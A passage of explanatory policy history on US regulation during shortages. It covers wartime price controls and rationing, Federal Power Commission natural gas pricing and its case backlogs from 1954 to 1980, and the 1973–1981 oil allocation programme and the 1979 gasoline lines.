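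Sellers also asked for individual price increases. The oil industry had one of the better claims, because submarines had made tankers dangerous and oil for the East Coast now moved by rail, which cost more. Ickes complained that the price office was too slow to allow for this, and the friction helped provoke his bid for more power. Disputes over whether ceiling prices reflected the true cost of supply arose again with fuel in the 1970s. Farmers, unions and businessmen also took their special cases to Congress and the White House. Byrnes, who was in charge of wages and prices before he moved to war mobilization, remembered the effort to hold them down as a bitter struggle.

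In April 1943 Roosevelt ordered the agencies to stop granting most price and wage increases. Byrnes's office had the authority to enforce the order on both prices and wages, which the price administrator alone had lacked. Between April 1943 and September 1945 the cost of living rose by only 4.8 percent, according to Gropman. Tax rises, war bonds, subsidies and rationing contributed to this result along with the price ceilings. The official figures also understate the rise, because a price index does not count thinner cloth, the disappearance of cheaper goods or under-the-counter payments.

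Congress restricted legal challenges so that the courts would not slow the system down. A seller who thought a regulation unlawful had to protest first to the price administrator and could then appeal only to a new Emergency Court of Appeals. Ordinary courts could punish violations but could not consider whether the regulation was valid. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a case about wholesale beef. It was harsh because a trader could go to prison for breaking a rule that his trial judge had no power to examine, and Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented on that ground.

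### Local boards and black markets

Under low price ceilings, scarce goods would have gone to whoever reached the shops first, so the office also rationed them. It began with tyres in January 1942 and later added sugar, petrol, coffee, shoes, meat and tinned food. More than 5,000 local boards, staffed mostly by unpaid volunteers, ran the system. At its peak the office had about 60,000 paid staff and several times as many volunteers.

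The boards had little to decide for most goods, because every person received the same book of coupons, whatever their income or occupation. Shops had to collect coupons as well as money, and they used the coupons to restock from their wholesalers. The coupons thus moved back up the supply chain to the producer, much as allotment numbers moved to the steel mill.

Rationing petrol required judgement because some people drove to work and others did not. All car owners could have a small basic ration, and anyone who wanted more had to convince the local board that they needed it. Boards therefore had to decide millions of cases individually instead of applying one rule to a whole class of people. The government could manage this only because the boards already had volunteers who knew the local roads and bus routes and were not among the experts that every other war agency was trying to hire.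 However, some boards were more generous than others, and members were ruling on their neighbours' requests.

Volunteers also visited shops to check prices. Professional investigators could never have inspected every seller in the country, so Congress let buyers who had paid too much sue for $50 or three times the overcharge, whichever was larger. The office could seek an injunction, suspend a seller's licence or press for prosecution.

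Black markets grew despite the controls. Butchers sold poor cuts as better grades, and landlords demanded a payment for the furniture. Some dealers would sell a scarce item only to customers who also bought something they did not want, and criminals printed large numbers of counterfeit petrol coupons. Meat was especially hard to police, because thousands of small slaughterers could work outside the large packing houses. Nobody knows how much trade took place this way. Officials worried about it constantly, but it was small enough that most households still got their rations at close to the legal price.

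### Ending the controls

The Controlled Materials Plan ended very differently from price controls. It ran for ten quarters and stopped with the war. By then metal was no longer scarce, and few people had any reason to defend or fight the controls.

Most rationing ended in the second half of 1945, but price ceilings stayed. Households had savings from wartime wages, and cars and refrigerators were still scarce. The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion's *Production Moves Ahead* (March 1946), a report to the president and Congress, still had a section on the danger of inflation. Manufacturers wanted higher prices before they increased production, but the price office wanted to see the increase first.

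The law behind the ceilings expired on 30 June 1946. Congress had passed an extension with so many concessions to producers that Truman, now president, vetoed it, and for nearly four weeks there were no controls. Consumer prices rose about 6 percent in July. Congress then passed a slightly stronger bill, which Truman signed. When ceilings on meat came back at the end of the summer, farmers kept their cattle off the market and butchers ran out of meat. Truman lifted the controls on meat in October. His party lost both houses of Congress on 5 November, and four days later he ended almost all the remaining controls.

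By June 1947 prices were about 18 percent higher than a year before. Some of that rise was earlier inflation that the ceilings had kept out of the official figures, and the rise might have been smaller if controls had lasted until supplies recovered. Rents were the main exception when controls were lifted. Housing shortages take longer to clear than meat shortages, and federal rent limits lasted into the 1950s.

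## Natural gas and the limits of case-by-case regulation, 1954 to 1980

The wartime price office froze most of the country's prices with one rule. In 1954 a court decision gave the Federal Power Commission a much smaller job, controlling what producers charged for natural gas that crossed state lines. The commission tried to do this one company at a time and fell years behind, even though the job covered only one industry and there was no wider emergency.

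Congress had set up the commission in 1920 to license hydroelectric dams, and later put it in charge of interstate electricity and gas. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, interstate gas prices had to be "just and reasonable". Producers drilled the wells and sold gas to pipeline companies, which sold it to the local utilities that served homes and factories. The commission regulated the pipelines but believed the act did not cover independent producers. In 1947 it asked Congress to make that explicit.

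### The Phillips decision

Phillips Petroleum, a large oil company, sold gas to five pipelines that served customers in 14 states. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Wisconsin* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Natural Gas Act covered producers like Phillips, so the Federal Power Commission suddenly had several thousand more companies to regulate.

A producer could raise its price by giving 30 days' notice. The commission could suspend the increase for up to five months while it held a hearing. If it had not decided by then, the producer could charge the new price, but had to refund any part that the commission later found excessive. A slow hearing therefore did the producer little harm, and the producer could file a second increase before the commission had ruled on the first.

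The commission began by treating producers like pipelines, setting each company's prices to cover its costs plus a fair profit. It started with Phillips. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Wisconsin v. Federal Power Commission* (1963), hearings opened in June 1956 and lasted almost 18 months, with four full studies of the company's 1954 costs. An examiner issued a decision of more than 200 pages in April 1959. In September 1960 the commission concluded that Phillips had spent $55.5 million on its interstate gas in 1954 and earned $45.6 million, so it owed no refund on the increases under review. By then the figures were too old to use for setting future prices, and almost a hundred other proceedings about Phillips's increases were still open.

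Setting prices by adding up costs suits a pipeline, whose investment is steadily related to the service it provides. A driller may spend heavily and find little gas, or spend little and find a large field. Wells often yield both oil and gas, with no obviously right way to divide the cost between them. Under this method, two companies that jointly owned a well could have different legal prices for the same gas.

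James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviewed the regulatory agencies for John F. Kennedy in *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (1960). He reported that the Federal Power Commission had 2,313 producer price cases pending on 1 July 1960. The commission estimated that its staff would need 13 years to clear them, that another 6,500 would arrive in that time, and that even with three times the staff it could not catch up until 2043.

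That date is more reasonable than it looks, because the staff could decide about 180 cases a year while about 500 arrived. Tripling the staff would raise decisions to about 530 a year, only about 30 more than the number of new cases, so the backlog would shrink slowly. The agency in the earlier worked example had spare capacity in normal months and could recover once the surge passed, but the commission needed almost three times its staff just to stop the backlog from growing.

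### Landis's diagnosis

Landis described the commission as the government's outstanding example of a "breakdown of the administrative process". He blamed the commissioners more than the size of the job and accused them of being unwilling to regulate.

Landis thought the commissioners had left the cases alone, hoping Congress would take them away. The commission's letters support him. In March 1955 a majority of the commissioners asked Congress to reverse the Phillips decision, but President Dwight Eisenhower vetoed a bill to do so the next year. The cases piled up, and by 1960 about $500 million was tied up in disputed producer prices. Landis doubted that refunds due after four to six years would ever reach the consumers who had overpaid.

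The commission had also done nothing to separate large producers from small ones. Senator Paul Douglas had calculated that exempting every producer that sold less than 2 billion cubic feet a year would remove 4,191 companies from its docket, which together had supplied only 9.26 percent of the gas that interstate pipelines bought in 1953. Landis may have overestimated how freely the commission could exempt small producers. In 1974, in *FPC v. Texaco*, the Supreme Court held that the commission could regulate them indirectly but could not excuse their prices from the "just and reasonable" test. Still, indirect regulation would have removed a great deal of paperwork, and the commission had not tried it.

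The most damaging evidence is the commission's failure to use a power it had requested. A company that wanted to sell more gas to an existing customer had to apply for permission, even if the price stayed the same. In 1942, at the commission's urging, Congress added section 7(f) to the act, which let the commission define a service area within which a company could expand without further applications. Five pipelines immediately applied for service areas. In 1944 the commission blamed the war for its failure to act, and in 1946 it asked the industry for its views and ignored the replies. Its staff recommended going ahead in 1947, but by 1960 the commission had never used the section and the five applications were still waiting.

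Landis thought a lack of money was part of the problem. After the Phillips decision, the commission's request for an extra $300,000 was cut to $100,000. But he said that hiring more junior staff does not help if the commissioners must decide every case themselves. One commissioner at a regulatory agency had testified to making 18,000 decisions in five years.

Landis wanted strong regulation and was advising a new president who would soon choose new commissioners, so he had reason to stress bad appointments. Kennedy's appointments partly tested his diagnosis. The new chairman, Joseph Swidler, was keen to regulate, and he reported on his first 18 months in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Suggested Improvements in the Administrative Process* (1963). The commission had required pipelines seeking a price increase to submit their whole case, checked by an independent accountant,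 so that its staff no longer had to audit the books first. It had also pressed companies to settle. Pending pipeline price cases fell from 90 to 41 during 1962, and the commission ordered refunds of more than $350 million over the 18 months.

Over the same year, the number of producer price cases rose from 2,756 to 2,905. Swidler said the commission could not reduce it significantly until it had finished setting prices for whole areas. Determined leaders could halve a backlog of 90 large cases by bargaining with a few dozen companies, but they could not bargain with thousands of them.

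### One price for a whole gas field

In September 1960, when it ended the Phillips case, the commission stopped basing prices on each company's costs. It divided the country's gas fields into areas and planned to hold full hearings, area by area, to set maximum prices. It immediately published interim guideline prices, without notice or a hearing, and said it would suspend increases that exceeded them.

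The guidelines worked quickly, as the wartime freeze had. By early 1963, Swidler said, prices at the well had been stable for 18 months, for the first time in the commission's history. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let the commission abandon the Phillips case. The dissenters called area pricing a "wild-goose chase" for which consumers would pay.

The hearings on the final prices were slow. The first, on the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, opened in December 1960 and led to a decision in 1965. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1968, in the *Permian Basin Area Rate Cases*, fourteen years after the Phillips decision. The scheme had these parts:

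- In Texas, producers could charge at most 16.5 cents per thousand cubic feet for gas from gas wells that they first committed to interstate sale after 1 January 1961. All other gas had a ceiling of 14.5 cents. A higher price could encourage drilling for new gas, but producers would sell the old gas anyway.
- The commission based the higher price on average national costs in 1960 and the lower one on past costs in the basin. Both included a 12 percent return on investment.
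- Producers could not apply for prices above the ceiling until 1968.
- Small producers did not have to cut their prices for low-quality gas, and the commission began work on reducing their paperwork.
- A producer in hardship could ask for special relief. The commission said that it would seldom agree, and declined to say in detail when it would.

Without the freeze on new applications, producers could have charged more five months after each ruling, and the commission would have had to begin again. The Court accepted the freeze because production costs had been steady, but it expressly declined to decide whether the commission could do the same when costs were changing. The justices reasoned that the act did not require the commission to use one formula for setting the ceilings, and that Congress could not have meant to give it powers too weak for the job.

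Area pricing replaced thousands of price cases with a few very large ones that each took years. According to counsel in a 1974 U.S. Supreme Court argument, the southern Louisiana hearing began in 1961 and produced a decision in 1968, which the commission later reopened. The Court settled the revised prices in June 1974. That month the commission replaced the area prices with a single national price for new gas, 42 cents per thousand cubic feet.

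### Did the ceilings cause the shortage?

By 1970 pipelines were cutting deliveries because they could not buy enough gas. Producers had warned of a shortage in the Permian hearings, where they argued that the country needed proved reserves of at least 20 times its annual production. The ratio had fallen from 32.5 in 1946 to 18.7 in 1963. The commission replied that a lower ratio was safe, and the Court agreed. Drillers had added more to reserves in 1965 than in all but two of the years since 1946, which supported that view.

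In January 1974 the commission's chairman, John Nassikas, told a Senate subcommittee that restrictive pricing was partly responsible for the shortage. *Need for Improving the Regulation of the Natural Gas Industry*, published that year by the General Accounting Office (GAO), sets out the commission's evidence. The ceilings did not apply to gas sold within the state that produced it, so a Texas producer could often get more from a Texas buyer than from an interstate pipeline, and new gas went to the in-state market. The ceilings also lagged behind inflation, which sped up around 1968, the year the Court approved the freeze. The number of gas wells drilled generally fell from 1962 to 1971, then rose after the commission allowed higher prices, by 29 percent in 1973 alone.

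The diversion to in-state buyers is the strongest part of this case, because it would have left interstate customers short even if the ceilings had no effect on drilling. The drilling figures are weaker evidence because many other things affect drilling, including equipment costs, taxes and access to offshore leases. The commission had found in 1971 that nobody could reliably forecast how much gas a given price increase would bring. GAO estimated that price rises made interstate gas cost distributors $3.3 billion more between 1970 and 1973, and that they bought 3.9 trillion cubic feet more than if sales had stayed at the 1969 level. It warned that these figures did not show that the price rises caused the extra sales.

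The area price ceilings probably contributed to the shortage, though the size of their effect is uncertain. Case-by-case pricing might have done no better, since the Phillips case took six years and set no future prices. But a mistake in an area price affects the whole field rather than just one company's gas.

The commission tried to relieve the shortage with exceptions, which created new casework. From 1970 it let producers make emergency sales above the ceiling for 60 days, and from 1972 it considered individual long-term contracts at higher prices. GAO counted 96 extensions of emergency sales that the commission's rules did not authorise. Another set of the commission's records showed about 133, and GAO could not reconcile the two. One producer with a long-term contract received about $828,000 more than the area price allowed because the commission did not rule on its application within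 six months. The commission eventually rejected the application, but customers could not get the money back.

### The backlog of 1979

In October 1977 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission took over most of the Federal Power Commission's work. Two years later it had 15,627 cases pending, some of them more than 17 years old, according to GAO's *Additional Management Improvements Are Needed To Speed Case Processing* (1980). This total covers every kind of case, so it is not directly comparable with the 2,313 producer price cases of 1960. Most cases still concerned gas. In March 1979 the commission was handling 10,861 gas cases, of which 9,981 had taken longer than its staff thought reasonable. Electricity, hydroelectric dams and oil pipelines together accounted for fewer than 1,300.

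GAO found several causes of delay:

- Companies sent in incomplete applications, partly because the commission's instructions were unclear. Some did so deliberately to get the staff's review started early.
- Lawyers reviewed the technical staff's work slowly, and the commissioners had delegated too few routine decisions. This last stage often took between half and three quarters of the total time.
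- The commission rarely settled common questions with a general rule, so companies argued the same points again in case after case.
- Fewer than 1 percent of cases went to a formal hearing, but those that did typically spent about two years there. They included almost half of the cases most important to the country's energy supply.

The commission was also short of staff. Officials said that their budget was adequate, but by early 1979 they had filled only 60 of 323 new posts. They had also moved about 200 people from the backlog to new duties under the energy laws that Congress passed in 1978, five years after the Arab oil embargo. Those laws extended the commission's authority to gas sold within states, about 45 percent of the market. Officials expected the transfers to slow work on the backlog for the next ten years.

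GAO had looked mainly for improvements the commission could make with its existing staff, money and laws, so it was likely to find faults in management. GAO did not estimate how much delay each fault caused.

The evidence that the case-by-case method was at fault is strongest for producer prices between 1954 and 1960. No likely budget would have tripled the staff, and the new leaders of 1961 could not reduce the backlog either. The commissioners kept to the method for six years and left section 7(f) unused because they were unwilling to regulate. In some areas, the commission could have examined the few largest producers and applied a simple rule to the rest. In the Permian Basin in 1960, five producers sold more than half of the interstate gas, and fifteen sold almost three quarters. However, the Phillips case suggests that examining even fifteen companies would have kept the commission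 busy for years.

Case-by-case pricing explains less of the 1979 backlog, because the commission had been setting price ceilings by area or nationally for more than a decade. But producers and pipelines still needed individual permission for many sales and construction projects, and those applications went through the same lawyers and commissioners as everything else. The lack of delegation and general rules probably mattered more to this backlog than the number of staff.

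GAO later reported that the commission had relied more on general rules and delegated more decisions. The commission did not ask Congress for wider powers to delegate, because companies were appealing few of the decisions its staff already made. Federal control of producers' prices lasted until 1993.

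## The oil shocks and emergency fuel allocation, 1973 to 1981

The Federal Power Commission fell years behind while regulating a single fuel. In October 1973 the government faced a shortage that reached most of the economy within weeks. After war broke out in the Middle East on 6 October, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipping oil to the United States. Many homes burned heating oil, and cars, trucks and aircraft could run only on oil products. Farmers needed diesel for tractors and propane for drying crops. Many power stations burned residual fuel oil, the heavy part left over from refining, and chemical plants used oil products as raw materials. All these users competed for the same supply of oil, because oil that a refinery turns into heating oil cannot also become gasoline.

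No agency was in charge of the whole problem. According to Rycroft's *The Federal Energy Administration* (1976), the country had no "energy policy" as such before the embargo, and many agencies made separate decisions about each fuel.

Officials were also trying to end price controls. President Richard Nixon had imposed general wage and price controls in 1971 under a law due to expire on 30 April 1974. Congress did not want oil prices to be freed with the rest, so in November 1973 it passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which required the president to control the price and distribution of crude oil and refined products. The general controls ended on schedule, but the oil controls, which were meant to be temporary, lasted nearly seven years longer.

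Congress gave the oil programme nine goals, including supplying farms and public services, protecting small refiners and independent dealers, sharing fuel fairly among regions, and interfering with the market as little as possible (O'Donnell and Glassman, *After the EPAA*). Congress knew that some of the goals conflicted and left the president to balance them, and the courts gave officials wide freedom to do so. This freedom protected the rules from legal challenge but gave staff little help in deciding whether a bus company or an independent filling station should come first.

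### Building an agency in five months

On 4 December 1973 Nixon created the Federal Energy Office to coordinate the response and run the new controls. He put William Simon, the deputy secretary of the Treasury, in charge, and Simon chose John Sawhill from the White House budget office as his deputy. According to *The Federal Energy Administration* (Anders, 1980), an official history, the Treasury's energy office became the core of the staff. Simon and Sawhill drafted others from the Interior Department's oil import office and from the energy division of the Cost of Living Council, which ran the general price controls. Some people stayed in their own agencies but reported to Simon, including Internal Revenue Service staff who enforced the fuel rules.

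Some of this borrowing was easy because general price controls were ending, and the Cost of Living Council would soon have had little use for its energy specialists. The tax service still had its usual work, however, so agents checking fuel prices were presumably not checking tax returns.

By April 1974 the office had 1,497 employees in Washington, spread across several buildings, and 982 in ten regional offices. Objectives changed "from month to month and even from week to week", and Sawhill thought it pointless to set up a formal system for reporting progress. He may have been right during the embargo, but without such a system the leaders had no regular way to check whether the programme was working.

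The office issued its main allocation rules on 15 January 1974, six weeks after it opened. The wartime Controlled Materials Plan had taken almost nineteen months from Pearl Harbor. But the full allocation system took much longer to put in place. The rules let state governments give a share of the fuel to people in difficulty, but GAO found that federal officials did not give the states procedures for doing this until 5 September. The embargo had ended almost six months earlier. Even so, the states allocated about 1.85 billion gallons of gasoline between March and November.

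Simon's staff also had incomplete figures on the country's oil reserves, fuel use and secondary stocks, meaning the fuel that wholesalers and dealers held in their own tanks. Without better figures on those stocks, officials could not tell whether a town was short because the refineries had sent too little or because somebody along the way was hoarding. The office drew up a plan to collect the data, but the figures were still incomplete when the next shortage came.

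### How the allocation rules worked

Wartime officials had rationed gasoline to drivers with coupons. In the 1970s officials divided fuel among dealers and other bulk buyers, and drivers then competed for it at the pump. GAO's *Iranian Oil Cutoff* (1979) explains how a refiner calculated each buyer's share of gasoline under the rules in force in the first half of 1979.

1. The refiner looked up what each customer had bought in the same month of an earlier year, called the base period. It had to go on offering gasoline to those customers, although they did not have to buy it.
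2. From its total supply for the month, the refiner took off the state set-aside, which was 3 percent, or 5 percent from June to September 1979. State officials decided who got this fuel.
3. The refiner then took off the fuel for priority users. The military and farmers could have everything they currently needed. Emergency services, energy producers, sanitation and telephone services, passenger transport and freight haulers could have their current needs multiplied by the allocation fraction.
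4. The allocation fraction was the amount left over, divided by what all the other customers had bought in the base period. If those customers had bought a million gallons and the refiner had 800,000 for them, the fraction was 80 percent, and each could buy 80 percent of its earlier volume. The refiner had to use one fraction for the whole country unless the energy agency approved a different one for some region.
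5. A company that thought its share unfair could apply to the agency for an exception.

A separate rule limited a refiner's prices to what it had charged on 15 May 1973 plus any increase in its costs since then. A refiner that charged less could "bank" the difference and, within limits, add it to later prices.

The allocation fraction confused almost everybody. GAO gives the example of a refiner that sold a million gallons in July 1978, including 950,000 to ordinary customers. In July 1979 it again had a million gallons, but now 50,000 went to the state set-aside and 100,000 to priority users. That left 850,000 for ordinary customers, so the refiner announced a fraction of 89 percent, although it was selling as much gasoline as before. Priority users also had a reason to exaggerate their needs, because the rules allocated them as much fuel as they currently required, and the agency saw signs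 that some had bought more than that. From August 1979 it limited them to the amount they had bought in the base period.

### What happens when demand moves

Allocating fuel according to what customers bought in a base period is a class decision. Regulators can apply it as quickly as the wartime price freeze, but it works badly if customers have moved.

Suppose a refiner supplies a seaside resort and a city. In July of the base period, drivers bought 400,000 gallons at the resort and 600,000 in the city. This July there is talk of a shortage, and some people stay home for fear of running out of fuel on the road. Drivers still want a million gallons in total, but only 250,000 of it at the resort. The refiner has 900,000 gallons. If we ignore priority users and the set-aside for simplicity, the allocation fraction is 90 percent.

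| Gallons in July | Resort | City |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in the base period | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Wanted now | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Allocated at 90 percent | 360,000 | 540,000 |
| Difference | 110,000 too many | 210,000 too few |

The refiner is 10 percent short, but the city is 28 percent short and the resort has more fuel than it can sell. If the refiner had shared the fuel according to current demand, both places would have been 10 percent short. Long lines in the city then persuade more people to stay home, which makes the mismatch worse.

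The state set-aside is too small to correct this. With a 5 percent set-aside, the state has 45,000 gallons to give out, and the allocation fraction falls to 85.5 percent. Even if the state sends all 45,000 to the city, drivers there get 558,000 gallons and are still 26 percent short. If the resort is in a different state, officials in the city's state cannot use the resort state's set-aside.

The agency tried to keep the base period up to date. The gasoline rules had originally used 1972, which penalised suburbs that had grown since then. Officials moved the base forward in February 1979, and from 1 May they used the twelve months from November 1977 to October 1978. They also let a dealer use a higher figure if its purchases that winter had been at least 10 percent above the base. This one rule settled many likely complaints. But no base period could show where people would want to drive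 during the shortage.

### The gasoline lines of 1979

Strikes in Iran's oilfields began in October 1978, and Iranian exports stopped on 26 December. They resumed in March at a lower level. Iran had supplied about 4 percent of the oil that Americans used.

GAO sent questionnaires to 19 large oil companies, which had about 75 percent of the country's refining capacity, and checked the answers at six. In the first four months of 1979 the companies lost about 1.1 million barrels a day compared with 1978. Iranian imports accounted for 630,000 barrels of this. Another 200,000 was lost because six multinational companies cut supplies to all their affiliates worldwide by the same percentage, whether or not an affiliate had used Iranian oil. One company cut supplies to its American affiliate by 101,000 barrels a day, although that affiliate had taken only 31,000 from Iran. Cuts by other producing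 countries and falling American output caused the rest of the loss. The companies replaced about 500,000 barrels a day, and GAO estimated the net national loss at 600,000 to 700,000.

By May and June 1979, drivers in many places were waiting in long lines for gasoline. GAO's *Effects in Washington, D.C., Area of 1979 Gasoline Shortage* (1980) reports that Washington received proportionately less gasoline than the country as a whole in the first seven months of the year, mainly because its suppliers had less to deliver. Its suburbs did not always get a proportionate share of the state set-asides either. Both the Department of Energy, which had taken over the controls in 1977, and the oil companies had the authority to move gasoline from one area to another, but neither used it to help Washington. Moving gasoline required someone to decide to do it, and the department had never worked out how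 severe an area's shortage had to be before it should step in.

Many dealers also asked for decisions. A filling station that had opened since the base period had no earlier purchases to count, and one that had grown slowly might fall below the 10 percent threshold for automatic relief. A decision that came in October was too late to help a dealer with summer sales. *GAO's Gasoline Allocation (1980)*, a review of the whole programme, reported "relentless demands for services" on a department with too few staff, poor information and unclear guidance. The country had more than 150,000 service stations, so if one in twenty had asked for a larger share, the department would have had over 7,500 cases, more than three times the number of producer price cases that Landis had found at the Federal Power Commission in 1960.

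The states, which had to run the set-asides, were no better prepared. The work came suddenly and without clear federal instructions. Audits of the oil companies started late and turned up many possible violations. Congress passed a law in 1976 to improve how the energy agency granted exceptions, but five years later the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Department of Energy gasoline-allocation program*, still recommended that the department rebuild the procedure.

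### What officials did not know, and what they said

The Energy Information Administration, the department's statistical office, collected most oil data monthly and published it weeks later. For more recent figures, officials used weekly estimates from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association. From these estimates they reported crude oil stocks of 320.7 million barrels at the end of March 1979, and later cut the figure to 308.7 million. GAO said it had no confidence in the department's estimate that the country was 700,000 barrels a day short in the first quarter, although GAO's own estimate for the first four months was close.

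Two of the gaps mattered a great deal during a shortage. Officials calculated demand from refinery output and changes in stocks, so when refiners supplied less, the statistics showed demand falling while drivers waited in line. Officials still knew almost nothing about the stocks of wholesalers and distributors, who bought about 45 percent of refiners' gasoline. Simon's office had identified that gap in the winter of 1973–74, but the department began collecting the gasoline figures only on 1 January 1980.

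The department's advice changed with little analysis behind it. In March 1979 it urged refiners to hold back from buying expensive oil on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes, but in May it indicated that some might need to do so. On 17 May the deputy secretary told a House subcommittee that refiners might have to make less gasoline to rebuild heating oil stocks. Four days later he told a Senate committee that refiners should use up crude oil and gasoline stocks faster to shorten the lines at gas stations.

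The Heritage Foundation's *Phantom Allocations and the Coming Heating Oil Shortage* (1979) reported that many people had concluded the oil companies invented the shortage. The announced allocation fractions encouraged this suspicion, because a company could announce a large cut even when little of its oil had come from Iran. A Justice Department-style statistical check would not have settled the matter. An article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation quotes an analysis of Mobil and Gulf, whose refineries had not run significantly short of crude. Their fractions still moved closely with those of companies that had run short, and the analysts could not explain why.

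Rumours added to the Department of Energy's work. Its *Final Report to the President on Oil Supply Shortages During 1979* (1980) lists allegations of gasoline dumped in the Mississippi at night, secret storage in western deserts and loaded tankers waiting offshore. Department staff checked pipeline and tank records, and the Coast Guard looked for the tankers. They found the claims generally unsubstantiated. GAO also found no evidence that the 19 companies had created the shortage or held more than normal stocks.

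### Lost oil, controlled prices and weak administration

From May to July 1979 refiners supplied 8.5 percent less gasoline than a year earlier, while total supplies of oil products fell 3.1 percent. Lost imports alone would not explain the larger drop in gasoline. The department estimated that drivers wanted between 520,000 and 690,000 barrels a day more than they could get.

Lower gasoline production accounted for 36 percent of the fall in gasoline supply, and reduced use of stocks for 64 percent. Refiners had drawn down their gasoline stocks in the summer of 1978, but in June and July 1979 they built them up. If they had let stocks fall to the level of July 1978, drivers would have had another 280,000 barrels a day, roughly half of the shortage. Refiners also produced 170,000 barrels a day less gasoline and 160,000 more petrochemical feedstock than they would have at the proportions of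 the two previous years.

The department thought refiners were holding stocks because they did not know whether they could get crude oil in the autumn. That is plausible, since some producing countries were moving from long-term contracts to the spot market, where prices were soaring. The loss of Iranian oil therefore hurt drivers both directly and by making refiners fear further losses. The department also had some part in this, because in February it had urged refiners to keep stocks high for the summer. In June and July it criticised them for being too cautious.

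Price controls are harder to assess. The best evidence against them comes from one large company that had used up its banked costs by September 1978, before the Iranian cutoff, and so could not raise its price. That price was well below its competitors', and in October and November demand for its gasoline ran about 12 percent above the previous year. The company began limiting its sales in December. The controls, rather than any loss of Iranian oil, explain its shortage. The shift to feedstock is also consistent with an effect from price controls, because the government did not control feedstock prices and the allocation rules covered how refiners distributed their gasoline but not how much they made. The department accepted that profit might have influenced some refiners' shift to feedstock.

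However, most refiners were charging less than the department's maximum, even during the shortage. The department said they were following the stricter voluntary guidelines of the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body trying to slow inflation. It also argued that the controls gave refiners no reason to hoard, because the price they could charge depended on their costs when they made the gasoline, not when they sold it. But this also meant that a refiner could earn no more by releasing gasoline in June, when drivers needed it most.

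Economists usually recommend dealing with a shortage by letting prices rise until people buy only what is available. The department assumed that a 10 percent price rise would cut gasoline purchases by only 1 or 2 percent. At that rate, with supply unchanged, the price would have had to rise by at least a third, and perhaps double, to end the shortage. Refiners would probably have released stocks before prices got that far. But elected officials were reluctant to risk such increases, which would have been hardest on poorer people who had to drive to work.

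By 1980 the department had turned against controls. The energy lawyers O'Donnell and Glassman note that it refused that May to bring them back for heating oil and diesel, saying that they neither increased supply nor reduced demand. O'Donnell and Glassman thought the whole experiment had been counterproductive. GAO's *The United States Remains Unprepared for Oil Import Disruptions* (1981) also recommended against price controls, but it rejected complete reliance on the market in an emergency. It proposed looking at a temporary oil tax to discourage use, with the money rebated to the public.

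Weak administration probably did little to reduce the total gasoline supply, apart from the department's early advice against spot purchases. It had a much greater effect on who went without. The Senate subcommittee called the allocation programme a failure that might have added to the lines, and blamed poor planning, the base period and conflicting goals. The department's inspector general and GAO had both criticised its emergency planning in the autumn of 1978, just before the cutoff. Congress had required a standby rationing plan by June 1976, but the department did not submit one until March 1979, and Congress did not approve it. GAO still wanted to repair the allocation programme in 1980, because the government had no other way to distribute supplies in a shortage of less than 20 percent.

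No single estimate shows how much each of these causes contributed to the gasoline lines. The national figures suggest that gasoline was scarce mainly because oil was lost and refiners were anxious. They don't show whether the gasoline reached the places where people wanted it, and there is strong evidence that the allocation rules kept some of it from getting there.

### From a temporary office to a department

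Congress replaced the Federal Energy Office with the Federal Energy Administration in June 1974 and authorized it for two years. The new agency nearly failed within months. Sawhill, who had succeeded Simon, resigned in October after proposing a higher gasoline tax, and President Gerald Ford had to withdraw his first choice to replace Sawhill. Frank Zarb took over in December and set up the formal structure and management system that Sawhill had thought pointless a year before. By then the agency had about 3,400 employees.

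The agency survived by taking on more duties. An act of December 1975 added appliance efficiency standards, grants for state conservation programmes, orders to power plants to burn coal instead of oil, and an emergency oil reserve. Another in August 1976 added help with insulating homes and extended the agency to the end of 1977. A sceptical article in the Washington Monthly argued that Congress kept giving the agency new energy laws because there was nowhere else to send them, and that officials had promoted many of the programmes themselves. The article also described how much of the leaders' time went to dealing with Congress, which had held 628 energy hearings in the term then under way. The agency had 46 people handling relations with Congress and 122 in public affairs.

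Many of these new tasks were worthwhile, but they competed with preparation for another embargo and made the agency very hard to close. President Jimmy Carter merged it with the government's energy research agency and the Federal Power Commission to form the Department of Energy, which opened on 1 October 1977. The new department inherited two sets of staff for budgets, personnel and policy analysis, and had to combine them. It had been open for less than fifteen months when Iranian oil exports stopped.

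### Decontrol, and what remained

Officials lifted the controls in stages. They freed heating oil, diesel and several other products in 1976, when supplies were comfortable, and began gradually decontrolling crude oil prices in 1979. Some decisions took much longer than necessary. GAO's *Federal Regulation of Propane* advised the department to drop its allocation rules for propane while continuing to watch large users, but propane stayed under control until the whole program ended.

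President Ronald Reagan lifted the remaining controls on crude oil, gasoline and propane on 28 January 1981, eight days after taking office. The underlying law would have expired that September anyway. Nine members of Congress, three states and several unions and consumer groups sued to keep the controls, but a federal court refused in March to block the order. The president kept some powers under other laws, mostly for defence needs or a declared emergency.

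One of the most durable results was a system for collecting energy data, which officials could use in any later shortage. Congress separated this work from policy-making in 1976 so that people would trust the figures, and it became the core of the Energy Information Administration. The system still had weaknesses in 1979. An accounting firm that examined it found that five large refiners had not falsified their reports, but that the office had too few data specialists of its own and depended on contractors who understood its systems better than its staff did.

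The other was the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, crude oil that the government stored underground for an emergency. Congress wanted it to hold 150 million barrels by the end of 1978 and 500 million by the end of 1982. The reserve is clearly surge capacity, because the oil is already there when imports stop. But the government did not use it to relieve the 1979 shortage, and could only stop buying oil for it. In 1981 GAO judged that, apart from the growing reserve, the country was no better prepared than in 1973, and that the department had no adequate plan for using the reserve.

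Enforcement continued after the controls ended in 1981. By September 1976, investigators had found $459.1 million in pricing violations and recovered $2.9 million through civil penalties. GAO's *Improvements Needed in the DOE Petroleum Pricing and Allocation Compliance Program* (1984) found that the Department of Energy was still settling alleged violations, and that in three successive budgets its enforcement office had not initially asked for enough money to finish the audits.

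## Financial reform after 2008 and studies of overloaded regulators

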